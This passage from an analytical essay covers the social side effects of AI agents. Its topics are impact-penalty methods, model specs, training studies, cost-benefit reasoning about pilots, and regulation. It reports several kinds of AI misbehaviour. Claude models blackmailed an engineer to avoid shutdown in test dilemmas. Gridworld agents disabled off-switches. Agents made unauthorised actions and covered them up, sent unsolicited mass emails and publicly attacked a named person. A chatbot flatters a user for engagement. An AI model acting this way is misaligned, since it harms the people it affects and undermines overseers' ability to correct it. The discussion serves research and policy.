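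Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university at first stood by its approval of the study, while the lead researcher received a warning. The university then announced an investigation and said the results would not be published, so the public learned almost nothing from an experiment whose risks the members had borne. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and considered legal action.

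A community could agree to a less harmful version of such an experiment. Its members might vote to allow AI-written comments in some weeks of the next three months, without knowing which weeks, and ban comments from invented victims. Anyone who objected could stay away. Members would be equally suspicious in weeks with and without AI-written comments, so researchers could still estimate the comments' effect. To estimate the effect of the suspicion, they would need a second community that had received no announcement.

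Consent is harder to obtain for experiments on whole towns, because a study of indirect effects has to measure users' neighbours, who never see the terms that users can accept. A town council could agree on residents' behalf to a test of a booking assistant, but its right to agree to a test that could affect their friendships is much less clear.

### When nobody is left for comparison

All these comparisons become weaker as a system spreads, and they fail when a change is slow and everyone has been exposed to the system. Suppose 40% of adults asked a neighbour for a favour in the year before personal agents became common, and 34% do so five years later. The earlier trend is the only guide to what would have happened without the agents.

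| Yearly fall before the agents | Expected after five years | Apparent effect of the agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 37.5% | −3.5 points |
| 1 point | 35% | −1 point |
| 1.5 points | 32.5% | +1.5 points |

A survey estimate of the old trend could easily be off by half a point a year, which is enough to make a harmful effect look beneficial. Even if the estimate were exact, something else might have changed in those five years, such as how many people work from home.

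Comparing heavy users with light users would not solve this, because people who already ask fewer favours may turn to an agent for that reason. Taking agents away from some people for a month would not solve it either. The drivers who lost automatic steering did not start giving way again, at least in the few rounds that followed, so a short break may show how people cope without an agent they are used to rather than how they would have lived if agents had never been introduced.

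Researchers could run a baseline survey while many people still have no agent, as was the case in December 2026. Since nobody knows which effects will matter, the survey would have to be broad, with questions about how often people apologise, whom they call in an emergency and how many favours they owe. Researchers could repeat it in places that adopt agents at different times, ideally with the order of adoption randomised. This would not reveal effects that spread from one place to another, or changes in habits that the survey left out.

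## Can a machine be designed to limit its own side effects?

Developers can design a machine to avoid side effects that nobody listed, if the machine can predict them. Effects that it can't predict are much harder to guard against, and these include many changes in how people treat one another. Some researchers have tried to build restraint into the reward that an agent learns to maximise. AI companies also write down principles and train their models to follow them.

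### A price on change

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare a vase with an omelette. An agent crossing a room in a hurry may break a vase that stands in its way, and an agent making an omelette has to break eggs. Both acts are irreversible, but only the broken vase is a side effect. A ban on irreversible acts would save the vase and rule out the omelette. Krakovna and colleagues instead subtract an impact penalty from the agent's reward:

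total reward = reward for the task − β × change from the baseline

The weight β sets how much change matters. To measure change, they use relative reachability, which is the average loss in the agent's ability to bring about each possible situation:

change = average over all situations s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(now, s), 0)

In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can still reach situation s and 0 if it can't. Suppose there are ten situations, and breaking either the vase or the eggs puts two of them out of reach. The change is then 0.2. If β is 1 and a shortcut that breaks the vase gains the agent only 0.1, the agent walks around the vase, without needing to be told about vases. If making the omelette gains it 5, it breaks the eggs.

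An older measure was based only on whether the agent could restore the baseline. Any irreversible act brought the maximum penalty, so an agent that had broken one vase could break a hundred more without further penalty. Relative reachability increases the penalty with each additional loss.

The measure works better for broken vases than for damaged friendships. Two friends who have drifted apart can usually make up, so the simplest version gives the agent no penalty for the years they lost. A stricter version also penalizes the agent for making situations take longer to reach, but the agent would need a list of the possible states of a friendship and an estimate of how hard it is to move between them.

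### Goals chosen at random

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure change by how well the agent could pursue other goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, replaces the reward R(s, a) for taking action a in situation s with

R(s, a) − λ × (Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|) / (Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅))

Here ∅ means doing nothing, Qᵢ is how well the agent could do at goal i afterwards, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The sums run over a set of stand-in goals. The fraction is the total change in what the agent could achieve, divided by what it could achieve after doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues give a simpler version that uses the plain average of the changes.

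Suppose an office agent has to free some disk space. Deleting an old contact list would earn it a reward of 1, and compressing the list, which takes longer, would earn it 0.9.

| Stand-in goal | After doing nothing | After deleting the list | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invite people to a party | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Find a plumber | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Tidy the calendar | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 11 | 9 |

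With λ at 0.67, the default in the experiments, deleting the list earns 1 − 0.67 × 9/20, or about 0.70. Compressing it changes none of the three goals and earns 0.9, so the agent compresses it. The list's owner may have really cared about keeping in touch with a former colleague. That goal isn't in the table, but it depends on the same list, so the penalty protects it too.

The main argument for the method is that a developer who doesn't know what people value can use arbitrary goals instead, because an action that ruins one goal usually ruins many. Turner and colleagues tested it in gridworlds, small simulated boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. They needed only five random goals to find one that discouraged the side effect, but would have needed an enormous number if goals were unrelated.

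The argument covers agents that don't know what people value, but not agents that don't know what their actions will cause. The office agent knew that it couldn't invite anyone without the list. The assistant that drafted the apology after the cancelled holiday did not know that the friend would suspect a machine, so it would have expected no change in its ability to achieve any of its goals, however many it had. The method also counts only what the agent itself could achieve, so an agent that spreads a rumour about someone it will never deal with again may lose nothing by it.

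The penalty also applies when an agent becomes better able to pursue other goals. Turner and colleagues chose this deliberately to discourage agents from evading shutdown, which would help them pursue most goals. But an agent that gets feuding neighbours talking again may find them easier to organise afterwards, and it would be penalised for that too. Raising λ to be safe can also stop an agent from completing its task. In the gridworlds, reaching the target ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue any other goal. Its reward for finishing was therefore 1 − λ, and it never finished when λ was above 1.

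### Other people's goals

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, count what other people can achieve. They start from the point that nobody needs to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. In simplified form, their agent maximises

α₁ × its own reward + Σ αᵢ × the expected value of the result to person i

The weights α are "caring coefficients", which can make the agent anything from selfish to selfless. Since the agent can't know what each person wants, it uses a probability distribution over what they might want.

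Suppose an agent is recruiting helpers for a charity run, and all the weights are 1. A mass mailing to 1,000 people earns the agent 10 but takes 0.01 from each recipient in time and attention. A single message to someone who would welcome it earns 6 and takes 0.01 from that person to read.

| | Agent's own reward | Cost to others | Total | Total if the agent's model omits the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
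| Mass mailing | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| One welcome message | 6 | 0.01 | 5.99 | 6 |

An agent with an accurate model sends the single message, as the AI Village agents might have done with their thank-you emails. If its model omits the burden on recipients, the penalty disappears and the agent chooses the mass mailing. A smaller error can have the same result. If c is the estimated burden per person, the mailing scores 10 − 1,000c and the single message scores 6 − c, so the agent chooses the mailing whenever c is below about 0.004. An agent that estimates 0.003 instead of 0.01 will send all 1,000 emails, although the same error would hardly matter in dealing with one person.

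How the developer combines harms to different people also matters. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also describe a version that counts only the harm to whoever ends up worst off. The mailing harms nobody by more than 0.01, so this version scores it at 9.99 and the agent sends it. But it would stop the assistant that slightly improves 999 friendships and badly damages one. A developer choosing between the versions has to guess whether many small harms or a few large ones are the more likely danger.

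Another version penalizes the agent for leaving people worse off than they were at the start, but gives it no credit for leaving them better off. This removes its reason to meddle in people's lives for their own good, but also its reason to help them. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that the agent might still do harm and then just enough good to make up for it. For example, it could wake a neighbour at midnight and water her plants the next day.

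A more basic limitation is that the other people in these models keep behaving as they have already learned to. In the models, recipients of the mailing lose a little time, but they never start ignoring genuine appeals from their neighbours. Even an agent that cares a great deal about other people could therefore miss this indirect effect, which is a change in habits of the kind Lucas described.

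### When people would have changed anyway

All of these penalties need a baseline, and people's relationships change on their own. Suppose two neighbours have quarrelled but will make up within a month if left alone. An agent penalized for every departure from the starting state has an incentive to stop them from making up.

Krakovna and colleagues call this "interference" and demonstrate it in a simulated sushi restaurant. A dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. The starting situation can't be restored once the customer has eaten the dish, so an agent that uses that situation as its baseline takes the dish off the belt. It could have reached its own target just as quickly without touching the food.

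Comparing the outcome with a world in which the agent never acted avoids this problem but creates another. In a second simulation, a vase is about to fall off the end of a belt, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had not acted, so an unbroken vase counts as a change. After collecting its reward, the agent has an incentive to put the vase back on the belt and let it break. By the same logic, an agent rewarded for reconciling two friends could reduce its penalty by restarting their quarrel.

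Krakovna and colleagues and Turner and colleagues therefore both prefer to compare each action only with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalised for each change once, when the change is made, and gains nothing by undoing it later. If the neighbours were about to make up anyway, their reconciliation is part of the baseline.

Comparing an action with doing nothing for one step can miss effects that take time. In one of Turner and colleagues' tests, the agent is shut down unless it disables its off-switch within the first two steps. If it does nothing on the first step, it can still disable the switch on the second, so waiting seems to make little difference. Under the paper's settings, for a goal that rewards staying on, staying on indefinitely is worth 250, and staying on after waiting one step is worth 249. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore 1, whereas a comparison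 with being shut down would give 250. The simplest version of the method failed this test. The proposed remedy is to simulate the futures that would follow from acting and from not acting, and compare them. For a friendship that cools over several months, the simulation would have to cover those months, and forecasts of how people will react are least reliable in new situations.

Doing nothing is also less neutral among people than in a gridworld. If an assistant has answered a friend's messages within a minute for a year, its sudden silence will seem like a snub. Similarly, if agents arrange every swap of shifts for the volunteers, one day without the agents would be chaotic. A step-by-step comparison with doing nothing therefore makes each further swap look harmless or even helpful. That comparison leaves out whether the volunteers would still be doing each other favours if the agents had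 never taken over.

### Removing the motive

Another approach removes the agent's incentive to cause change instead of penalizing the change. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses the term "delicate" for things that are easy to manipulate and hard to set a proper target for, such as a person's political beliefs. The method calculates the agent's reward as if the delicate thing had developed the way it would have under some default action, so the agent gains nothing by changing it.

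They illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects the 10. With a path-specific objective, the agent calculates as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does, so it calculates no benefit from pushing and goes the long way.

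The method could also discourage flattery. Suppose a chatbot's flattering reply scores 4 from the user's rating, plus 3 because it lowers her opinion of her friend, which brings her back to the chatbot more often. A frank reply scores 5, so ordinary training favours flattery by 7 to 5. Treating the user's opinion of her friend as delicate removes the extra 3, so training then favours the frank reply by 5 to 4. But if the frank reply also happens to turn her against her friend, the objective does not penalise this.

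Accidental side effects can even increase an agent's reward. When Farquhar and colleagues gave the ice-cream agent a 10% chance of making a random move at each step, it sometimes knocked the person into the river by mistake. It then took the short way, which was now clear, and its average reward rose from 1 to 1.43.

Another test of path-specific objectives used a simulated system that recommends articles. The simulation had ten types of user and ten types of article, and users grew fonder of whatever they were shown. An ordinary system gradually made its users' tastes more predictable. Path-specific objectives slowed this drift with no meaningful loss of accuracy but did not stop it. Users' tastes drifted even when the system recommended articles at random.

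The method is therefore safe only if accidental influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly robust to such influence, but say this is hard to prove. The narrow-road experiments give reason to doubt that everyday courtesy is also robust. Automatic steering was not rewarded for ending turn-taking, but turn-taking ended anyway, so removing an incentive would not have preserved it.

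Developers must also decide in advance what is delicate, which they can't do for an effect that nobody has thought of. And the method doesn't suit an agent meant to reconcile people, because the agent has to change how they feel about each other.

### Few tests with language models

Most of this evidence comes from very small simulated worlds. An agent in a gridworld has five possible moves and can try them thousands of times, whereas a language model can write almost anything to a person it will contact only once. Few published studies test impact penalties with language-model agents. One of them, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), reports that a related penalty cut ethical violations in a text-based adventure game from 21.5% to 12.7% at a similar reward. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a game with fictional characters.

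*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures how often agents overstep but does not test a penalty for side effects. In the study, 11 language models each carried out 201 tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. The models did something unauthorised in 15.2% of runs, such as writing to the wrong person or doing more than the user had asked. The rate was 38.8% when the request was ambiguous and averaged 8.4% in the other tasks. Models that completed a similar share of tasks differed in this rate by a factor of up to 4.7, which suggests that an agent can be much more careful without being much less useful.

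The benchmark checks what the agent did, but not how people responded. The drafted apology would have passed because the user approved it and it went to the right friend.

### Principles in place of penalties

A written principle can cover situations nobody has a formula for. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, has been organised around five values since 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address.

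Three of the five values are directly relevant to side effects. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the "foreseeable consequences" of a model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of everyone affected. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, which favours leaving the volunteers to settle their own rota.

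Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes some of the Spec's social examples. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model should help them think it over without deciding for them. If it writes a birthday invitation for Leo, a friend who has recently stopped drinking, it should suggest ramen and mini-golf and not mention his sobriety. A user who wants a $150 airline fee waived "by any means" has not authorised the model to invent a death in the family.

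These answers are sensible, but a thoughtful person could have foreseen each problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that several considerations already settle many of the new examples, so readers learn little from them about difficult cases. A harder example would be an apology that is kind, accurate and approved by the user, but that the friend may recognise as machine-written.

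The Spec also has a principle called "Control and communicate side effects". Mowshowitz notes that the update moved it from the root level, where users can't override it, to the user level, where they can. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the principle now has clearer guidance on authorisation and on trade-offs between goals. One good reason to give users this control is that someone warning a street about a gas leak should be able to disturb a thousand people. But users can also waive the principle when the side effects fall on others, who then have to rely on the Spec's other rules about harm and care.

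Anthropic calls its equivalent document Claude's constitution. Both companies face the problem of getting a model to apply such a document in situations it doesn't describe. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec.

### Whether training carries over

Anthropic has published the most detailed evidence on this question. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied older Claude models that sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They compared several kinds of training:

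- **Examples of good conduct in similar dilemmas.** About 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted temptation reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%.
- **The same kind of dilemma, with reasons.** The researchers had a model write its answers under instructions such as to admit uncertainty, respect established norms and leave final decisions to humans. They then removed the instructions and trained on the answers, which explained the model's ethical reasoning more fully. Misconduct fell to about 3%.
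- **Advice to people.** In these conversations the user faced the dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice. Misconduct fell almost to zero with about one twenty-eighth as much data as the researchers needed to get a similar result from the dilemmas themselves.
- **Documents and stories.** Texts about the constitution, together with fiction about AIs behaving well, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

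The result for advice is the most relevant to social side effects because the training was quite different from the test. A model trained to help people with their dilemmas behaved better when it faced a dilemma itself. It also did better on a broader set of automated checks than models trained on dilemmas like those in the test. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training directly on such dilemmas can make a model look safe on the test while it still misbehaves elsewhere.

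A related experiment suggests that written principles can steer what a model learns from examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models first on documents about a set of principles and then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on the same examples could end up with different values if the documents were different.

Seven months after Kutasov and colleagues' report, another Anthropic researcher was more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentions that Claude and other systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions.

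The two accounts can be reconciled. Kutasov and colleagues found that some training carries over and some doesn't, and they say their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in other situations. Their experiments show what well-designed training could do for smaller, older models in a few kinds of dilemma. Lindsey summarises experience with newer models in a much wider range of situations, though a summary can't show which methods failed or how often. His assessment is the safer guide for an agent about to do something new among strangers, but the experiments are better evidence on which training to try next.

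Neither account measures the kind of restraint needed in the friends' quarrel. Blackmail is plainly wrong, and a model can refuse it without predicting what anyone will do next. But a model will leave a user to write her own apology only if it predicts that its help could spoil it. Training on reasons might make a model check for this more often, which would be useful even if its predictions were often wrong. It could then tell the user that a short note in her own words might be better received.

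It is also becoming harder to check whether a model has considered the question. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If the assistant that drafted the apology worked this way, its log might not show whether it had considered the friend's likely reaction.

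## How much caution is justified, and what outside limits follow?

If developers can't make a machine foresee how people will react, the simplest safeguard is to keep it from acting among them until someone knows more. The argument for holding back has three premises and a conclusion:

1. When a machine intervenes in a new social setting, some of its effects are unknown.
2. Unknown effects do more harm than good overall.
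3. Holding back avoids them at little cost.
4. People should therefore hold back unless the known benefit is large.

Few would deny that some effects are unknown. It is much less clear that they are mostly harmful, or that holding back costs little.

### Are unknown effects mostly harmful?

Econlib's *A Second Order Examination of Unintended Consequences* compares policymakers to a layman locked in a medical warehouse with a patient he can't talk to. The layman has every drug at hand but doesn't know what is wrong. One might help, but there are far more ways to damage a body than to heal it, so he should do no more than bandage wounds and clear the airway. By the same reasoning, the unknown effects of meddling in a society are far more likely to be bad than good.

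The comparison is convincing for a random change to something that works well. But groups also get stuck in situations that nobody wants, as in the colour game, where a few random moves by bots helped. Most machine interventions also aren't random. A polite note by a model trained on human letters is close to what people have long written to one another. The argument is therefore strongest when an agent does something unprecedented in a group whose members already get on. A reader commented under the post that doctors had to treat patients badly before they could learn to treat them well.

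The economist Albert Hirschman distrusted such arguments because people had used them against so many reforms. His 1988 lecture *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, from what became his 1991 book *The Rhetoric of Reaction*, traces one objection from the French Revolution to the American welfare state. This "perversity thesis" holds that a reform will produce the opposite of its intended effect. Related objections are that a reform will change nothing (futility) or endanger an earlier achievement (jeopardy). Opponents can raise such objections to any reform, because nobody can rule out unknown effects. *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022) notes that they come from the left as well as the right.

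One of Hirschman's cases shows that fear of a side effect can do harm. Critics of England's Poor Laws argued that helping the poor encouraged idleness and so created more poverty. In 1834 Parliament limited relief to workhouses, where conditions were meant to deter people from applying. The law led to riots, and Hirschman counts loss of community among evils that could be worse than the idleness the law was supposed to prevent.

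Hirschman accepts that reforms sometimes backfire, but thinks this happens less often than people claim. Some side effects are welcome, and people overlook them because they need no remedy. When a side effect is harmful, it more often cancels only part of the benefit. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, reports, for example, that when cars use less fuel per mile, people drive more, which cancels up to a third of the fuel saving. Hirschman adds that policymakers usually proceed step by step and can correct their mistakes as they go.

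The political theorist Jeffrey Friedman, whose reply Econlib summarises, objects that we can't count successes and failures reliably without the knowledge that is in dispute. He also argues that a policy rests on hope if its defenders say only that its side effects might be good. This is a fair objection to releasing an agent on those grounds, but the mere possibility of harm is no better a reason to withhold it. Hirschman's point about correcting mistakes is stronger, but people can correct mistakes only if somebody notices them. The harm to Cabot's boys took decades to emerge, so step-by-step correction is a better safeguard against a burst of unwanted emails than against a slow loss of friendships.

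### Do unknown effects cancel out?

The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that we can't leave unknown effects out of a decision just by assuming they are as likely to be good as bad. We can't see most consequences of any act, so he doubted that we could use consequences to decide what to do.

Hilary Greaves's 2016 reply, *Cluelessness*, considers someone who helps an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which changes who meets whom and eventually which children are conceived. Those children's actions will matter far more than the help did.

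Unforeseen effects do not actually cancel out. If an act has 10,000 of them, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, their sum will on average be about 80 away from zero, far more than a foreseeable benefit of 1. But the expected sum is zero. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a future dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. So the foreseeable benefit determines whether the act is worth doing.

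This reasoning treats two possibilities as equally likely because nothing favours either. Lenman objects that such a rule can contradict itself. If you know nothing about a book's colour, the rule gives red a probability of one half when the options are "red" and "not red", but one tenth when red is one of ten listed colours. Greaves answers that the rule needs limits but is too useful to abandon, since medical statistics relies on something like it. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a blog post with the same title as Lenman's paper, claims more modestly that it is at least reasonable to ignore effects about which we know nothing.

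Agents often raise a harder problem, which Greaves calls complex cluelessness, where there are real reasons on both sides and it is unclear how to weigh them. Her example is a charity that hands out bed nets against malaria. The nets save children's lives, which affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments about whether that does good or harm in the long run. The residents' association faces a similar problem. Its agent's letters might bring neighbours together or make them ignore one another's notes, and there is no reason to expect the two effects to be equally strong.

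Philosophers disagree about how serious a problem cluelessness is. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) rejects Greaves's distinction and concludes that the problem is bigger than she thinks. Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, considers it less of a problem for people who, like the association, want to do good in the near term.

One response that Greaves explores is to use a range of probabilities. Suppose releasing an agent is worth +10 if it proves harmless and −20 if it proves harmful, and the evidence is compatible with any probability of harm, p, from 20% to 50%. The expected value of a release is

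10(1 − p) − 20p = 10 − 30p

which runs from +4 down to −5. Under a liberal rule, a choice is acceptable unless some alternative is better at every probability in the range, so both releasing the agent and withholding it are acceptable. Under a restrictive rule, a choice is acceptable only if no alternative is better at any of these probabilities, so neither is. Neither rule favours caution as such. Better evidence would help more, because if p turned out to be below one third, a release would be worthwhile.

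### Waiting can make control harder

Deciding not to use an agent also has side effects. If the residents' association shelves its plan for a year, some elderly people may go through a heatwave without a visit. These people are harder to identify than those annoyed by a letter, because nobody knows whom a volunteer would have visited.

A technology can also become harder to change while people wait for evidence. David Collingridge described this dilemma in 1980. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but people know too little about its effects to say what to change. By the time the effects are clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. His example was the car, whose design was still easy to alter in 1908, when nobody could foresee the air pollution it would cause.

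*Social Control of Technological Risks* compares the dilemma with later experience and finds it less crippling than it sounds. Regulators have done well where a new technology causes harm in a familiar way, as when a new engine emits known gases, and in civil aviation, where a few expert organisations build caution into equipment and routines. They have had more trouble where the harm depends on how people respond to the technology, as with smartphones, and where a single name covers many different things, as with "artificial intelligence". Social interventions by machines have both of these features. The same drafting assistant can repair one friendship and damage another, so a rule aimed at the assistant itself may easily fail to prevent the harm.

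In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling complain that people often cite the dilemma but neglect Collingridge's remedies. He recommended keeping several options open, choosing technologies that still work tolerably when someone has made a mistake, and preferring many small units to a few large ones. With agents, this would mean the volunteers keep their own phone list, so that they could manage if they had to switch the agent off.

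### What a pilot is worth

A pilot is the obvious way to learn before committing oneself. Suppose again that a release is worth +10 or −20, that both are equally likely, and that nobody can undo the harm. Releasing the agent at once is worth

½ × 10 + ½ × (−20) = −5

on average, so never releasing it, which is worth 0, is better. Now suppose a harmless pilot costs 1 and reveals which case is true. The developer then releases the agent only if it is harmless:

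½ × 10 + ½ × 0 − 1 = 4

Economists call the value of learning before an irreversible step "quasi-option value". *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) distinguishes this term from related ones. Here the information is worth 5, and the pilot costs 1.

A real pilot may miss the harm. Let q be the chance that it reveals harm if the agent is harmful. If the developer releases the agent after every clean pilot, the plan is worth

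½ × 10 + ½ × (1 − q) × (−20) − 1 = 10q − 6

| Chance that the pilot reveals harm (q) | Chance of harm after a clean pilot | Best choice after a clean pilot | Value of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | Release | 4 |
| 80% | 17% | Release | 2 |
| 60% | 29% | Release | 0 |
| 40% | 38% | Don't release | −1 |
| 0% | 50% | Don't release | −1 |

In this example, the pilot has to catch more than 60% of harmful agents to be worth running. If it catches less than 50%, even finding no harm shouldn't change the developer's mind. The last row describes harm that appears only at full scale. If only ten people in a town use a booking assistant, for example, hardly anyone would notice the appointments it takes from other people. A small trial can also stay below the threshold at which a behaviour starts to spread.

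*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) concludes that if people can learn about a harm only by using a system, and can reverse its release, it may be best to release it quickly and watch, because they learn little by waiting. For example, if the figures of +10 and −20 are yearly and withdrawing the agent ends the harm, a full release loses 5 on average in the first year but reveals whether the agent is harmful. The developer then keeps the agent only if it is harmless, which is worth 5 on average in each later year, so the average total is positive by the end of the third year.

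Reversibility is therefore crucial but easy to overestimate. A company can withdraw software in a day, but people may not regain the habits the software displaced. When adoption is irreversible, Gans finds that the best choice may be to hold back or to release the system to only part of the population.

Developers may also run too few pilots because they don't bear the harm their systems do to other people. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose approval in two stages. A regulator first either allows a full release or requires a trial with a limited number of users. After a trial, it either allows the release or requires the system to be withdrawn. They prefer this to a tax on expected harm because a regulator can't see how dangerous a developer believes its system is. In their model, a larger trial is more likely to be informative, but in some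 cases only a full release is certain to be informative.

Some companies already hold limited trials voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues mention Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. A restricted release suits risks that selected users can find by looking for them, but is less suitable for discovering what happens to a town when everyone in it has an agent.

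Opponents of regulation can use the same reasoning. AEI's *The Value of Waiting* argues that lawmakers should often wait to see where problems arise, because a premature rule may be a bad one. *Radical Optionality* replies, in effect, that regulators need years to build up the capacity to act, so waiting until the uncertainty is gone may be too late. Lawmakers can address both concerns by building that capacity now and giving early rules an expiry date.

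### Limits from outside the machine

These calculations support rules that keep mistakes small, visible and easy to undo. They don't support a general ban, because many interventions can be reversed with little effort and their harms quickly become apparent. Several narrower limits follow, though few have been properly tested.

A rule that agents may write only to people who have agreed would have prevented the kindness emails. The AI Village agents' later web form followed such a rule, with consent boxes and a limit on requests. AI Digest quotes one agent's new principle that kindness without a chance to refuse "is just pressure with a smile." Nobody knows how many people would have used the form. The rule would have prevented the one confirmed warm reply too, since it came from someone who hadn't asked for an email. A lonely neighbour may be the least likely person to fill in a form, so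 the residents' association could have a volunteer make the first contact and ask whether the agent may write. The rule also wouldn't protect the friend of a friend, who never hears from the agent.

**Caps on messages.** A cap limits how much an agent can do before someone notices a mistake. It has to apply to the operator, because operators can add agents. If each of the ten agents in AI Village had been allowed five messages to strangers a day, together they could still have sent 200 in the four days before the ban. A cap of five a day for the whole project would have allowed 20. This calculation is not evidence that caps improve relations between people. Caps can also delay useful messages. At 50 letters a day, the residents' association would need 40 days to reach its 2,000 households, and many letters would arrive after the heatwave had ended.

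A forum could limit bots to, say, 10% of its members. Any particular figure is hard to justify, since in the petition example a single bot among a hundred people could change the outcome. A limit on the share of posts would be more useful than one on accounts, because a few bots can be very active. Tsvetkova and colleagues report that Wikipedia has far fewer bots than human editors, but that bots make a disproportionate number of the edits. Either kind of cap can exclude helpful bots. In the colour game, bots held three of the 20 positions, or 15%, which would exceed a 10% cap on accounts.

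Tsvetkova and colleagues conclude that covert bots cause more trouble than bots that declare what they are. Wikipedia's bots are registered and labelled, and editors treat them as extensions of their owners, so people can complain to the owner. Twitter's covert bots have spread misinformation and inflamed conflicts. This contrast is only suggestive, because the two sites differ in many other ways and people who build covert bots often intend to cause trouble. Disclosure may also reduce some benefits. In research their review covers, a few covert bots that always cooperated could make people more cooperative, while groups with identifiable bots did no better than groups without any. Other covert bots also failed to increase cooperation, so this loss is uncertain. The case for disclosure is still strong, because people who later discover a hidden bot may start to doubt one another.

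**Human approval of public acts.** Human approval might have stopped MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh, but reviewing 100 posts a day at three minutes each would take five hours. It makes more sense to require approval only for acts that are public and concern a named person. Wikipedia approves each bot in advance and then lets it make routine edits by itself, which works because its bots mostly follow simple rules. Approving an agent in advance gives less assurance about what it will do.

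**Variety among models.** Trading programs often react to the same news in the same way. Tsvetkova and colleagues explain that such programs did not cause the American "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden plunge in share prices, but made it worse. On Wikipedia, by contrast, other bots and human editors still removed vandalism, though more slowly, when the anti-vandalism program ClueBot NG stopped working. However, variety can mean using worse models. Suppose the best model makes a serious mistake in 2% of cases and three others do so in 4%. Sharing the work equally among all four raises the average to 3.5%, but lowers the risk that every agent makes the same mistake at once. Variety also does not help everywhere, since mixing models did not reliably lower prices in Lee's simulated markets.

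**Automatic halts.** Stock exchanges suspend trading when prices fall by a set amount, which gives people time to find out what is going on. An agent could similarly stop when too many recipients complain or block it. In AI Village, a rule to stop all emails at the first complaint would have spared everyone further down the list. Halts are useful against fast, visible harm but almost useless against slow estrangement, because friendships have no measure like a share price to trigger one. A halt can also stop good work. If complaints from 1% of recipients were enough to halt the residents' association's agent, 20 hostile households out of 2,000 could end the scheme for everyone.

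### What authorities can do

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission its most direct powers over the companies that make general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their market access and fine the companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

These powers can cover diffuse social effects only in part. The Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to society as a whole. A widespread loss of trust between friends could qualify. But as under the Digital Services Act, an unforeseeable effect counts only after it has happened, and someone then has to connect it to a model's capabilities. The Commission can test how often a model flatters its users, but such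 a test won't show whether those users later apologise to people they have wronged.

The Act also bans systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm, and it requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI, unless this is obvious. Neither rule would probably have covered the apology after the cancelled holiday, because the assistant did not manipulate anyone and the friend was corresponding with a person. Europe's rules on unsolicited email probably wouldn't have covered the kindness emails either, because those rules apply to marketing and the agents weren't selling anything.

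Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage approval, and the Commission has much of the second stage but not the first. It can restrict a general-purpose model after release, but the AI Act doesn't require developers to get its approval beforehand. Regulators have experience with limited trials. In 2015 Britain's financial regulator introduced "sandboxes", in which firms test products on a limited number of customers under supervision, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted the idea. The AI Act also provides for sandboxes, but companies can choose whether to take part. A sandbox for personal agents would also have to include the people around the users, because a trial that follows only users would miss the indirect effects.

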